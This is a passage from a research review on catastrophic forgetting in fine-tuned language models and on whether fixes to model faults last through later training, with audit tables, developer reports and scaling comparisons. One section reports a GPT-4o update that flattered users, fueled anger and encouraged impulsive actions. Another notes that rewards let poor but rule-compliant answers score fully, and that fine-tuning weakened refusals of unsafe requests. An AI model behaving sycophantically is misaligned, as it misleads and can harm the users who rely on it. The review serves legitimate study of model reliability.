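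The second round in that experiment taught the fault directly, so it can't show whether unrelated training brings a fault back. The rise in attack success rates after training on code, summaries and science questions is better evidence that it does. Bach and colleagues attribute the damage from large-gradient examples in their experiments to the model reverting toward its pretrained state, but the first-order rule can account for the same damage without any such reversion.

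Developers could collect more direct evidence by saving a model's wrong answers before correcting it. If the model later gets the problem about Judy's classes wrong again and answers $2,925, the original fault has probably returned. A different wrong answer would suggest that the later round of fine-tuning caused a new fault.

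## Audits of released models and reports from developers

Researchers designed most of the experiments so far to produce or prevent forgetting. Companies that release models have other aims, and they mix many kinds of training data, test repeatedly and can discard a version that turns out worse. To see how much forgetting remains in models that people download, Harmon and colleagues paired each of nearly 30 released models with the model its developer had started from. They gave both models the same questions from almost 100 subject tests, repeated every test at least three times, and counted flips with their adjustment for lucky guesses.

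### Released models and their starting points

Harmon and colleagues call forgetting low if it affects less than 10% of all test cases, moderate from 10% to 20%, and high above that. Most pairs fell in the low or moderate range. The table shows a selection of pairs. Its last column gives the loss divided by the share of questions the starting model knew, after the same adjustment for guessing.

| Released model | Further training | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Share of known answers lost |
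|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1, 32B | Small set of reasoning examples | 3.9% | 6.2% | 5% |
| QwQ, 32B | Reasoning | 5.4% | 10.3% | 7% |
| Qwen 2.5, 32B | Instructions | 6.7% | 8.2% | 9% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder, 7B | More pretraining, on code | 7.6% | 6.2% | 13% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | Instructions | 10.8% | 11.4% | 20% |
| Nemotron Code Reasoning, 7B | Large set of code problems | 17.7% | 6.7% | 28% |
| OpenMath2, 8B | Large set of mathematics problems | 28.8% | 4.2% | 53% |

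These losses are mostly smaller than those in laboratory studies. Harmon and colleagues rated the forgetting in seven of ten earlier studies as high. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, supervised training on instructions lowered the scores of a Llama model with 8 billion weights on other tasks by an average of 27.8 points. When Meta tuned its own model of that size to follow instructions, gains slightly outweighed losses. Meta and Chen's group used different tests, so the comparison is rough.

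Even so, "moderate" forgetting can be substantial, as with the Llama model, which lost about a fifth of what it had known. The two models at the bottom of the table, which their developers trained heavily on a single kind of problem, forgot as badly as any model in a laboratory. Across the reasoning models, Harmon and colleagues found more forgetting after training on one or two domains than after training on a broad mixture, and little forgetting when the training set was small.

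The largest losses were usually in the groups labeled "culture" and "knowledge". Llama 3.1 lost 25.3% on culture, about a third of what it had answered correctly before. But the culture group contains only two tests, one on sports and one on recommending movies. The knowledge group combines general facts with counting objects and answering questions about short stories. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model lost 23.4% on this group after instruction tuning, but only 5.3% on history, law and other liberal arts and 4.5% on science and technology. The audit is therefore weak evidence that instruction tuning damages factual knowledge in general.

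Differences in the prompts may also have caused some flips. Harmon and colleagues showed worked examples to models that had only been pretrained, because those models often can't answer in the right format otherwise. They gave chat models instructions instead and asked them to reason step by step. A pretrained model and its chat version therefore differed in both prompt and weights, and either difference could change an answer. Comparisons between two chat models don't have this problem.

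Another reason to expect small losses in an audit like this is that developers choose which version to release. Suppose a developer trains ten candidate versions that lose between 2% and 20% of their earlier abilities, and releases the one that lost 2%. Auditors will measure a 2% loss, although the typical candidate lost much more. The audit is good evidence about what users receive, but it can't show how often fine-tuning breaks something that the developer then notices and repairs.

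### Abilities, defaults and formats

Thede and colleagues took seven released chat models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families and trained them further themselves on legal or medical material mixed with general examples, much as a law firm or hospital might. They tested what the models can do when prompted well, what they do by default, and how reliably they follow instructions and formats.

Default behavior and performance across languages (counted here as an ability) changed most. The table shows changes from the released model after supervised fine-tuning on the legal mixture, averaged over the model sizes in each family.

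| Measure | Kind | Qwen | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Instructions and formats | −2.1% | −2.9% | −13.5% |
| Covering the relevant points | Default behavior | −0.9% | −18.5% | −14.1% |
| Length of answers | Default behavior | −3.4% | −39.3% | −35.8% |
| Use of lists, tables and similar formatting | Default behavior | −6.9% | −46.5% | −41.3% |

By comparison, scores on knowledge and skills fell by 4.3% for Llama and 11.3% for Gemma. The ability to answer in a required format fell by 9.2% for Llama and only slightly for the other two families. Llama's performance across languages fell by as much as 29.4%. The third kind of measure was not stable in every case, since Llama also became 16.6% worse at tracking a conversation over several turns.

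A shorter answer with fewer bullet points isn't necessarily worse, and Thede and colleagues accept that some of these changes are matters of preference. Part of the gap between defaults and abilities therefore comes from counting style changes as forgetting. Other defaults are closer to corrections. After the same training, Gemma's tendency to attempt requests with missing information fell by 54.9%, and Llama's by 17.5%. These drops aren't necessarily harmful either, because declining to guess is sometimes right. Failing to refuse dangerous requests is more clearly harmful, and even the gentler of their two training methods weakened those refusals somewhat.

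Direct preference optimization trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely. Under matched conditions, it lowered scores by 2.7% on average, compared with 12.7% for supervised fine-tuning, and applying it after supervised fine-tuning recovered some of the losses. Llama's score for following instructions, for example, rose from 13.5% below its starting level to 1.7% below. But preference optimization also reduced refusals of unsafe requests, by 1.1% for Qwen and 7.1% for Llama. These losses matter here because most corrections change a model's default behavior.

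The two groups disagree about whether broad training data reduces forgetting. Thede and colleagues replaced their legal mixture with an equally large general one and found no consistent benefit, as some abilities held up better and others worse. Their comparison was controlled, whereas the released models that Harmon and colleagues compared also differed in their starting points and amounts of data. However, the legal mixture was already half general, so it was never as narrow as a set of mathematics problems. One plausible explanation is that making narrow data somewhat broader helps a great deal, but broadening it further helps little. Larger models usually forgot less in the audit of released models, but not in Thede and colleagues' tests.

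Two groups tried merging, which averages a model's weights from before and after training to try to keep the best of each. Thede and colleagues found that moving the weights back toward the original reduced forgetting but lost some of what the model had just learned. Harmon and colleagues got a small overall improvement with the reasoning model OpenThinker, whose training had changed the weights by only 1.8% of their original norm. With its successor OpenThinker3, where the change was about 20%, the merged model often repeated words or phrases without reaching an answer. Merging with the starting model is therefore an unreliable way to restore a lost correction after heavy training.

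### How Llama 2 lost its rhymes

Developers' reports can reveal losses that happened before release. *Llama 2* (2023) describes one at Meta. The company trained five successive versions of the chat model with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a separate reward model, trained on people's comparisons of answers, scores the chat model's output. For the early versions, the latest model wrote several answers to each prompt, and Meta trained the next version on the highest-scoring answer to each.

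Up to the third version, the developers trained each new version of the model only on answers chosen from the version just before it. The third version was better overall, but it struggled more than its predecessors to write rhyming lines in poems. The developers then added the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data, and report that this solved the problem. They judged the rhymes by reading them and give no figures for the loss or the recovery.

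The rhyming skill may have faded from the training data rather than been overwritten by later training, even though this looks like a textbook case of forgetting cured by replay. Each new version started from the pretrained base model, so the third version's weights had never gone through the first version's training, and it could learn good rhyming only from the second version's answers. If few of the selected answers rhymed well, it would have had little to learn from. Smaller training steps or frozen layers could not have helped, because there were no earlier chat weights to protect. Bringing back old examples works whether a skill was overwritten or faded from the data, which favors replay when developers don't know which happened.

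Meta's developers also checked whether a new version was worse than the previous one. In the next round of collecting human preferences, they used both versions to write answers, so people compared the two on fresh prompts. This takes little extra work and can show whether the new version is worse overall. It would rarely detect the return of a narrow fault, such as an error in problems about weekdays, unless somebody wrote a prompt of that kind.

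### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

A correction can also fail because the developer changes what training rewards. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's early assessment of the cause.

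OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, including ones for correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The company believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

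A hypothetical example shows how changes that are harmless alone can do this together. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.6 and a flattering one 0.3, while two new signals each score the honest answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If the developer adds one new signal with a quarter of the total weight, the honest answer still wins, 0.575 to 0.45, so testing each signal separately would not reveal a problem. If the developer adds both, each with a quarter of the weight, the flattering answer wins, 0.60 to 0.55.

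As in Sabbaghi and colleagues' experiment with a helpfulness reward, the new reward favored the old fault, in this case sycophancy. The GPT-4o case is a weaker example of catastrophic forgetting in the strict sense. According to OpenAI's general description of its updates, the company starts from a pretrained base model and then applies supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The balance of rewards, which OpenAI had to get right again in each update, was at least partly what limited sycophancy.

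OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its required pre-release tests measured it. The results of the tests it did run looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the company released the update anyway. By Sunday, April 27, two days after completing the release, OpenAI could see the problem. It changed the system prompt that night. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

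Going back to an old version is the surest way to restore a lost correction, since the old weights still contain it. But it also undoes all of the update's improvements. It is practical only soon after a release, before the developer has added several more corrections to the faulty version.

### Reinforcement learning one domain at a time

NVIDIA has published unusually complete measurements of how each round of training affected the results of earlier rounds. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe models with 8 and 14 billion weights that went through supervised fine-tuning and then five stages of reinforcement learning, each on one domain. They repeated most of their tests after every stage. The table follows an 8-billion-weight model that can answer either immediately or after reasoning.

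| After this stage | Answer quality | Exact instructions | Mathematics | Programming contests | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 70.0 | 70.8 | 72.8 | 56.7 | 26.1 |
| Human feedback | 90.1 | 50.1 | 75.0 | 67.2 | 28.2 |
| Exact instructions | 88.0 | 90.4 | 75.2 | 66.7 | 28.3 |
| Mathematics | 87.0 | 92.1 | 81.9 | 67.4 | 30.6 |
| Programming contests | 87.8 | 90.7 | 80.5 | 71.5 | 31.6 |
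| Software repair | 87.9 | 90.2 | 80.1 | 71.1 | 37.2 |

Wang and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning stages rarely damage what earlier stages taught, and the last three rows support this. After three further rounds on mathematics and code, the score for following exact instructions was within 0.2 points of its earlier value. The developers attribute most of the small changes in those rows to variation between test runs. They also used no penalty for moving away from the earlier model, which fits Chen and colleagues' finding that such a penalty usually makes little difference.

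The second row is a large exception. Training on human feedback lowered the score for following exact instructions from 70.8 to 50.1, so the model kept at most 71% of its earlier successes. The other two models lost 20.8 and 13.6 points at the same stage. Wang and colleagues attribute the drops to training prompts that resembled those in the test and a reward that favored answers people like, even when those answers broke a strict rule such as a word limit.

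The next stage created the opposite risk. A program checked whether each answer obeyed its instructions, so a badly written summary could earn full reward as long as it was short enough. In early attempts, this undid some of the gains in answer quality. For the models that always reason first, the developers solved most of the problem by combining the two rewards:

reward = 1 + S(quality score) if the answer obeys the instructions

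reward = 0 if it does not

Here S is a function that maps the quality score to a value between 0 and 1. An answer that follows the instructions gets 1.5 if its quality is average and almost 2 if it is excellent, while any answer that doesn't follow them gets 0, however well written it is. For the model in the table, the developers instead trained exact instruction following only in the mode without reasoning. This stage then lowered answer quality by 2.1 to 3.6 points across the three models. Reversing the order of the two stages gave much worse results.

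Conflict between the rewards did more damage than the number of stages, which matters to developers who make one correction after another. Mathematics and programming both reward correct answers, and neither has much to do with word limits. Training on human feedback and on exact instructions rewarded conflicting changes to the same kind of answer, much as corrections for harmful compliance and for over-refusal do.

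In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, the next generation of the model, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) extended the method to more domains, including tasks in which the model acts as an agent. They still describe training by domain as highly resistant to forgetting, but acknowledge that scores can fall as the training tasks become more complex. To recover lost scores, they also save intermediate versions of the model and use the best one in each domain as a teacher. The current model then writes its own answers and learns from the teacher for that domain.

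This resembles the frozen copy that Marek and colleagues used in a tiny language model, with a different copy for each skill. It could work for corrections too, if the developer saved the version in which each correction worked best. But choosing which saved version to use as the teacher requires a test for each correction, so the developer can't identify the best version for a fault that nobody tests for.

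### Missing tests of old faults

These audits and reports mostly measure skills. Harmon and colleagues include a safety group, but it consists of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as moral disputes, business ethics and common falsehoods. A model can answer these correctly and still help someone write a threatening letter. Harmon and colleagues also left this group out when the starting model was only pretrained, because such a model needs worked examples, which would influence its behavior. Their audit therefore has no safety results for ordinary instruction tuning.

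Where Harmon and colleagues did use the safety questions, averages again hid losses. The 7-billion-weight s1.1 model, trained on a small set of reasoning examples, lost 7.5% of the questions and gained 9.4%, so its average improved even though it lost about 15% of its earlier correct answers. The largest safety loss in the audit, 19.5% for OpenMath2, calls for caution because the starting scores listed for that model are identical to those of the pretrained Llama 3.1. This seems to be one of the comparisons they meant to exclude.

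Developers publish benchmark scores far more often than retests of faults they have already fixed. OpenAI describes its safety tests for major launches in public reports called system cards, but it didn't announce the April 2025 update in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle. Outsiders also can't always tell whether a new version was trained from the old one or from a new base model. A returned fault looks the same to users either way, but later training can have overwritten the correction only if the new version was trained from the old one. If the developer started from a new base model, it may have failed to teach the correction again.

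After the rollback, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its pre-release checks. If it published the results for each new version, outsiders could see whether a single correction lasted through successive updates of a widely used model.

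## Comparisons across model sizes

If larger models forget less, developers can expect to lose fewer corrections as their models grow. Studies that compare sizes disagree about whether this happens. According to a summary by Graldi and colleagues, Ramasesh and colleagues found in 2022 that larger pretrained image models forgot less than smaller ones, but that size helped little when training started from random weights. A year later, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, found that forgetting grew with size in language models. (This is not the group that studied the artificial language in 2026.)

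Harmon and colleagues cite the 2023 study as evidence that forgetting gets worse with model size, while Shenfeld and colleagues cite it among work suggesting that larger models forget less. The study's own tables show forgetting increasing with size, at least by the measure it uses. Thede and colleagues and Han and colleagues also compared language models of different sizes.

| Study | Weights | Later training | Measure of forgetting | As size increases |
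|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | 1.1 to 7.1 billion | Five writing tasks in sequence | Percentage fall in test scores | Forgetting grows |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | 3 to 14 billion | Chemistry questions | Old scores at each level of the new score | No change |
| Harmon and colleagues | Released models, including 7 and 32 billion | Whatever the developer did | Flips from right to wrong, adjusted for guessing | Forgetting falls in most stages |
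| Thede and colleagues | 4 to 80 billion | Legal or medical data | Percentage changes on 28 benchmarks | No consistent trend |
| Han and colleagues | 160 million to 12 billion | Korean text | Rise in prediction error on old text | Forgetting falls if the amount of new text is fixed |

### Larger models had more to lose

Luo and colleagues fine-tuned four sizes of the BLOOMZ model on five tasks, one after another, including simplifying sentences and writing headlines. After each task, they tested the models on general knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension. They measured forgetting as the percentage fall from the starting score, averaged over the five rounds. On the knowledge test, forgetting rose steadily with model size, from 9.5% in the smallest model to 18.4% in the largest.

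The knowledge questions have four options, so guessing gives a score of about 25%. The smallest model started at 27.2%, which left its score little room to fall, while the largest started at 33.1%. All four models ended between 23.8% and 25.6%, close to the score from guessing. The study suggests that the larger models' scores may have fallen further because they started higher.

The reading test also has four options, but the models stayed further above chance on it, so it allows a better comparison. The last column of the table shows the share of each model's original lead over chance (its score minus 25 points) that remained at the end.

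| BLOOMZ size | Reading score before | Reading score after | Reported forgetting | Lead over guessing kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion | 36.8% | 27.3% | 18.0% | 19% |
| 1.7 billion | 42.7% | 30.1% | 24.3% | 29% |
| 3 billion | 48.3% | 31.4% | 27.6% | 27% |
| 7.1 billion | 48.8% | 33.1% | 26.8% | 34% |

By this measure, the largest model kept the most and the smallest kept the least, the reverse of the headline finding. But this reversal did not hold in mT0, a second model family in the same study, where the lead retained in reading fell from 45% at 1.2 billion weights to 34% at 3.7 billion. The study is therefore weak evidence for a trend in either direction.

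Models of the same size can also differ greatly in how much they forget. LLaMA and Alpaca both have about 7 billion weights, and Alpaca is LLaMA after general instruction tuning. They started within about two points of each other on the knowledge test, but LLaMA's reported forgetting was 34.6% and Alpaca's was 18.1%. That gap is bigger than the one between the smallest and largest BLOOMZ models.

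Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared supervised and reinforcement learning. With supervised fine-tuning, their 8-billion-parameter Llama model lost more points on other tasks than their smallest Llama model did, whichever new task they learned. A model with a higher starting score has more points to lose, so this doesn't show that the larger model kept a smaller share of its abilities.

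Harmon and colleagues count flips from right to wrong as a share of all test cases. This biases the measure against larger models, which have more correct answers to lose. If a small model answers 30% of the questions correctly, a large one answers 70%, and each loses a tenth of its correct answers, forgetting is 3% for the small model and 7% for the large one. To match the small model's 3%, the large model would have to lose only about 4% of its correct answers. Forgetting nevertheless fell with model size after instruction tuning, and fell slightly with size after further pretraining on code or mathematics. These results are more convincing because the measure is biased against them.

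They also report that larger pretrained models forgot less when developers trained them directly on reasoning. When developers instead trained chat models on large reasoning datasets, no single factor, including size, explained how much the models forgot.

After instruction tuning, flips from wrong to right also tended to become rarer as models grew, although one sentence in the paper describes an increase. One possible reason is that larger models have fewer near ties between a right and a wrong answer, so the same change in scores reverses fewer answers. But the audit compared released models, and a company may tune its largest model more carefully than its smallest, so the audit can't separate the effect of size from the effect of more careful tuning.

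### Learning rates can reverse the ranking

A learning rate that suits a small model can badly damage a large one. Han and colleagues show this with the Pythia models, training each on 40 million tokens of Korean. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, released the Pythia models so that researchers could compare sizes.

The damage to the models' predictions of English and code is reported in nats. A model's error on a token, measured in nats, is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct token. If the average error rises by 1 nat, the probability of the correct token typically falls to 1/e, or about 37%, of what it was. A rise of 0.1 nats leaves about 90% of the original probability, and a rise of 3.1 nats leaves less than 5%.

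| Learning rate | Forgetting, 160 million weights | Forgetting, 12 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.49 nats | under 0.025 nats |
| 0.00003 | 1.45 nats | 0.10 nats |
| 0.0003 | 3.1 nats | 6.0 nats |
| 0.001 | 5.2 nats | 6.6 nats |

The large model forgot far less than the small one at the two lower learning rates, but more at the two higher ones. No developer would choose the higher rates for the large model, because they also left it worse at Korean than before. But researchers who used one high rate for every model size could conclude that forgetting grows with size, and those who used one low rate could conclude the opposite.

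Luo and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00002 for every BLOOMZ model. They trained the smallest models on half as many processors as the large ones, with the same number of examples per processor at each step. Unless they compensated in some other way, the small models took about twice as many training steps, which could have made them forget more.

Thede and colleagues also used one fixed training configuration for all seven models. They conclude that size alone doesn't predict forgetting, but larger models did better in every trend they found. Losses in citing sources were worse in smaller models. Losses in mathematics and in covering the relevant points occurred mostly in small and medium models, as did the drop in attempting requests with missing information. Refusals of unsafe requests, which are closer to corrections than these other behaviors, showed no clear dependence on size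 after direct preference optimization.

The large group has only two models, one with 70 billion weights and one with 80 billion. The 80-billion model is a mixture of experts, which uses only a fraction of its weights for each token, while the other models use all of theirs. Two models that differ this much provide only weak evidence of a trend.

Shenfeld and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train Qwen 2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights on chemistry questions. They again compared the best trade-offs from many settings, which is fairer in one respect than comparing one run per size. The larger models started with better general abilities, but at every size high accuracy in chemistry came with a substantial loss elsewhere.

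That is good evidence against the idea that a few times more weights will solve the problem. But it covers only one task and less than a fivefold range of sizes, and they didn't repeat the comparison with reinforcement learning. The lowest supervised learning rate they list is 0.00001. An even lower rate might have separated the three curves, because larger models often need lower rates, and Joshi and colleagues eliminated most forgetting in another experiment partly by lowering the rate.

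### New data per weight

In Han and colleagues' Pythia runs, forgetting fell from 3.1 nats at 160 million weights to 0.10 at 12 billion when each model was trained at the learning rate at which it learned the most Korean. Size may not account for all of this drop, because every model read the same 40 million tokens, so the larger ones had much less new text per weight.

| Pythia size | New tokens per weight | Learning rate | Forgetting |
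|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 0.25 | 0.0003 | 3.1 nats |
| 160 million | 0.25 | 0.00003 | 1.45 nats |
| 410 million | 0.10 | 0.0001 | 0.66 nats |
| 1.4 billion | 0.028 | 0.0001 | 0.47 nats |
| 6.9 billion | 0.0058 | 0.00003 | 0.11 nats |
| 12 billion | 0.0034 | 0.00003 | 0.10 nats |

The 3.1-nat figure comes from a run in which training broke down. The smallest model forgot 1.45 nats at the learning rate used for the 12-billion-parameter model, so the fair ratio of forgetting between the two is about 14 to 1 instead of 31 to 1.

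The drop in forgetting between 1.4 and 6.9 billion weights also coincides with a cut in the learning rate. The same cut reduced forgetting from 0.63 to 0.14 nats in a Qwen model with half a billion weights. The 12-billion-weight Pythia model forgot a similar amount at that lower learning rate, but the comparison is rough because the two model families split text into tokens differently.

When neighboring sizes used the same learning rate, the larger model had little or no advantage. At a rate of 0.00003, the 410-million-parameter model forgot 0.080 nats after training on code and 0.043 after mathematics, while the 1.4-billion-parameter model forgot 0.083 and 0.056. The larger model forgot less only after training on Korean. Korean also left out more of the models' old vocabulary than any other new material, and Han and colleagues locate much of the damage in such omitted vocabulary.

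Han and colleagues then trained the two largest models on four times as much Korean. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, forgetting was 0.109 nats after a 40-million-token run and 0.305 nats after a 160-million-token run with the same peak learning rate. In the 12-billion-parameter model, trained at a learning rate of 0.00001, it rose from less than 0.025 nats to 0.076. In the 410-million-parameter model, training on ten times as much code raised forgetting from 0.32 to 1.27 nats. More new data therefore brings back at least part of the forgetting that size seemed to remove.

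Forgetting appears to grow less with additional text when measured at checkpoints within the longer runs. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, it was already 0.238 nats after 40 million tokens, reached 0.311 after 80 million, and then stayed level. The early figure is high because the learning rate was still near its peak. In the shorter run, the learning rate had already decayed by 40 million tokens, which cut forgetting by more than half for the same amount of text. Forgetting in the longer run may have levelled off because it had reached its limit or because the learning rate was falling.

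Han and colleagues say that the largest models forget little because they are "underfed, not because they are large". This goes beyond what their data show. As they acknowledge elsewhere, size and tokens per weight change together under a fixed budget, so the main series can't separate their effects. The longer runs show that the amount of new data matters, but they don't rule out a separate effect of size.

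A scaling law would express both effects in one formula. Such laws, which researchers fit to many training runs, are common for pretraining error. A simple candidate for forgetting is

forgetting = c × (D / N)^b

where D is the number of new tokens, N is the number of weights, and c and b are constants that the data must supply. If the formula is right, a model with ten times the weights can take ten times the new data and forget the same amount.

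The Pythia results allow a rough check of the formula. Comparing the 160-million and 12-billion models at a learning rate of 0.00003 gives b ≈ 0.62. The extra Korean in the 6.9-billion model gives b ≈ 0.74, and the extra code in the 410-million model gives 0.59. These values are fairly close, but with b at 0.6, forgetting after code should have halved between 410 million and 1.4 billion weights, and the forgetting didn't change. A few runs from one model family are too few to support a law, and a usable law would have to include at least the learning rate and the kind of new data.

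Even a good law of this type might be of little use for predicting whether corrections last, because a round of training can be tiny compared with the model and still reverse particular answers. Jin and Ren's smaller FLAN-T5 model was trained for 30 steps on each of 46 errors. At a generous estimate of 500 tokens a step, that comes to about 0.0009 tokens per weight, roughly a quarter of the figure for the 12-billion-parameter Pythia. Yet about a third of the corrected answers were wrong at the end of the LoRA runs.

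### Width, depth and pretraining

Research on image classifiers may explain some of the disagreement. Adding units to each layer makes a network wider, and adding layers makes it deeper. As Graldi and colleagues recount, Mirzadeh and colleagues found in 2022 that wider networks forgot less even without pretraining, while deeper ones did not. Wenger and colleagues replied in 2023 that the advantage of width disappeared with longer training.

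Graldi and colleagues explain both results by the link they found between forgetting and changes in a network's features. In their analysis, the changes that training makes to the hidden units are proportional to

γ / √N

where N is now the width and γ is a number that divides the network's output. In the usual setup γ is 1, so the features change less as the network gets wider. Going from 64 units to 4,096 makes the ratio eight times smaller. In an alternative setup, called the maximal update parameterization, γ grows in proportion to √N, and the features of a wide network change as much as those of a narrow one.

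In experiments with image classifiers of many widths, wider networks forgot less under the usual setup. Under the alternative setup, width did not reduce forgetting, and the curves for the wider networks almost coincided. The researchers also reexamined Wenger's experiment and found that longer training, at reasonably large learning rates, changed the features more, which would explain why the benefit of width had disappeared.

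The effect of depth fits the same account. In both setups, adding layers increases the change in features, which should increase forgetting. When Graldi and colleagues rescaled the network to keep that change constant, depth did not change forgetting, though they call this evidence preliminary.

Their experiments also suggest why pretraining matters. They split a larger image collection into sequential tasks with either few or many classes each. When each task had many classes, the network learned features from the first task that also worked for the later ones, so the features hardly changed after that. Wider networks did forget less in this case, which matches both the finding of Ramasesh and colleagues about pretrained models and the 1993 result that pretraining made small networks more resistant to interference.

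If language models behave like these networks, size should help most when the new material resembles what a model already knows, and least when the model has to build new features. That is a reasonable hypothesis about fine-tuning, but the networks were image classifiers trained with a simpler optimizer than most language models use. The amount of feature change that gave the best final accuracy was about the same at every width. If this also holds for language models, developers could look for safe settings on a small model and use them on a large one.

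### Corrections at different sizes

These studies measured skills, knowledge, default behavior or prediction error. None followed specific corrections through later training at several model sizes. Jin and Ren's LoRA runs come closest. At the end of those runs, 67.4% of the corrections still worked in the smaller FLAN-T5 and 78.3% in the larger one.

If both tests covered 46 errors, the larger model kept only five more corrections than the smaller one, which could easily be chance. Reliably detecting a gap of this size would take about 260 corrections per model. Each model also had its own set of errors, and the larger model's may have been easier or harder to keep fixed.

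Results about skills may not carry over to corrections, because a larger model usually has a stronger tendency to do what pretraining taught it. That should help it keep old knowledge but could make corrections that go against pretraining easier to lose. In Ji and colleagues' experiments, safety fell faster at first in versions of TinyLlama that had more pretraining. Those versions were all the same size, so this is evidence about the amount of pretraining, not the number of weights.

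The tested models are also far smaller than today's leading ones. Companies rarely publish the size of their best models, but some open models have a trillion weights or more, while the controlled comparisons stop at 12 or 14 billion. The jump from 12 billion to a trillion is proportionally about as large as the whole Pythia range, over which the effect of size was uneven and depended on the learning rate. Shenfeld and colleagues likewise say nobody knows whether their relation between KL divergence and forgetting holds at the scale of the leading models.

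One experiment could answer most of these questions, but it would need a single family of models, pretrained on the same text, at five or more sizes from about 1 billion to several hundred billion parameters. A second model at one of those sizes, pretrained on much less text, would show how much of any trend comes from the amount of pretraining rather than the number of parameters.

The corrections would have to be the same for every model. This is difficult because large and small models make different mistakes, and large models make fewer. The researchers could plant faults, for instance by training every model to say that a week has one weekday instead of five, and then correct them. Planted faults may be shallower than natural ones, so the researchers should also correct mistakes that all the models make without being trained to. In both cases, they should train on each correction until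 every model gets the answer right equally often, say 95% of the time. Otherwise one model might start with firmer corrections than another.

The researchers would then make the corrections in 50 rounds of 20, in several random orders, and retest all the earlier ones after each round. They would ask every question many times and in several wordings. If retention is around 80% and corrections fail independently, about 900 corrections per model are enough to detect a difference of five percentage points. They would also test similar questions that call for the opposite response, so that a model can't score well by refusing everything. For each model size, they would try several learning rates and compare runs that learned the new corrections equally well.

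To separate size from the amount of data, the researchers would follow the corrections with a round of ordinary training. Three of the runs could look like this:

| Model size | New tokens | New tokens per weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 10 million | 0.01 |
| 10 billion | 10 million | 0.001 |
| 10 billion | 100 million | 0.01 |

Suppose the small model keeps 70% of its corrections, and the large model keeps 90% after 10 million tokens but only 70% after 100 million. That would suggest that data per weight matters and that size has little effect of its own. If the large model still keeps 90% after 100 million tokens, size protects corrections even when the new data grow with it. If it keeps 70% in both runs, neither size nor data per weight explains how many corrections survive. Developers of larger models should then expect to lose corrections at about the same rate as developers of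 smaller ones.
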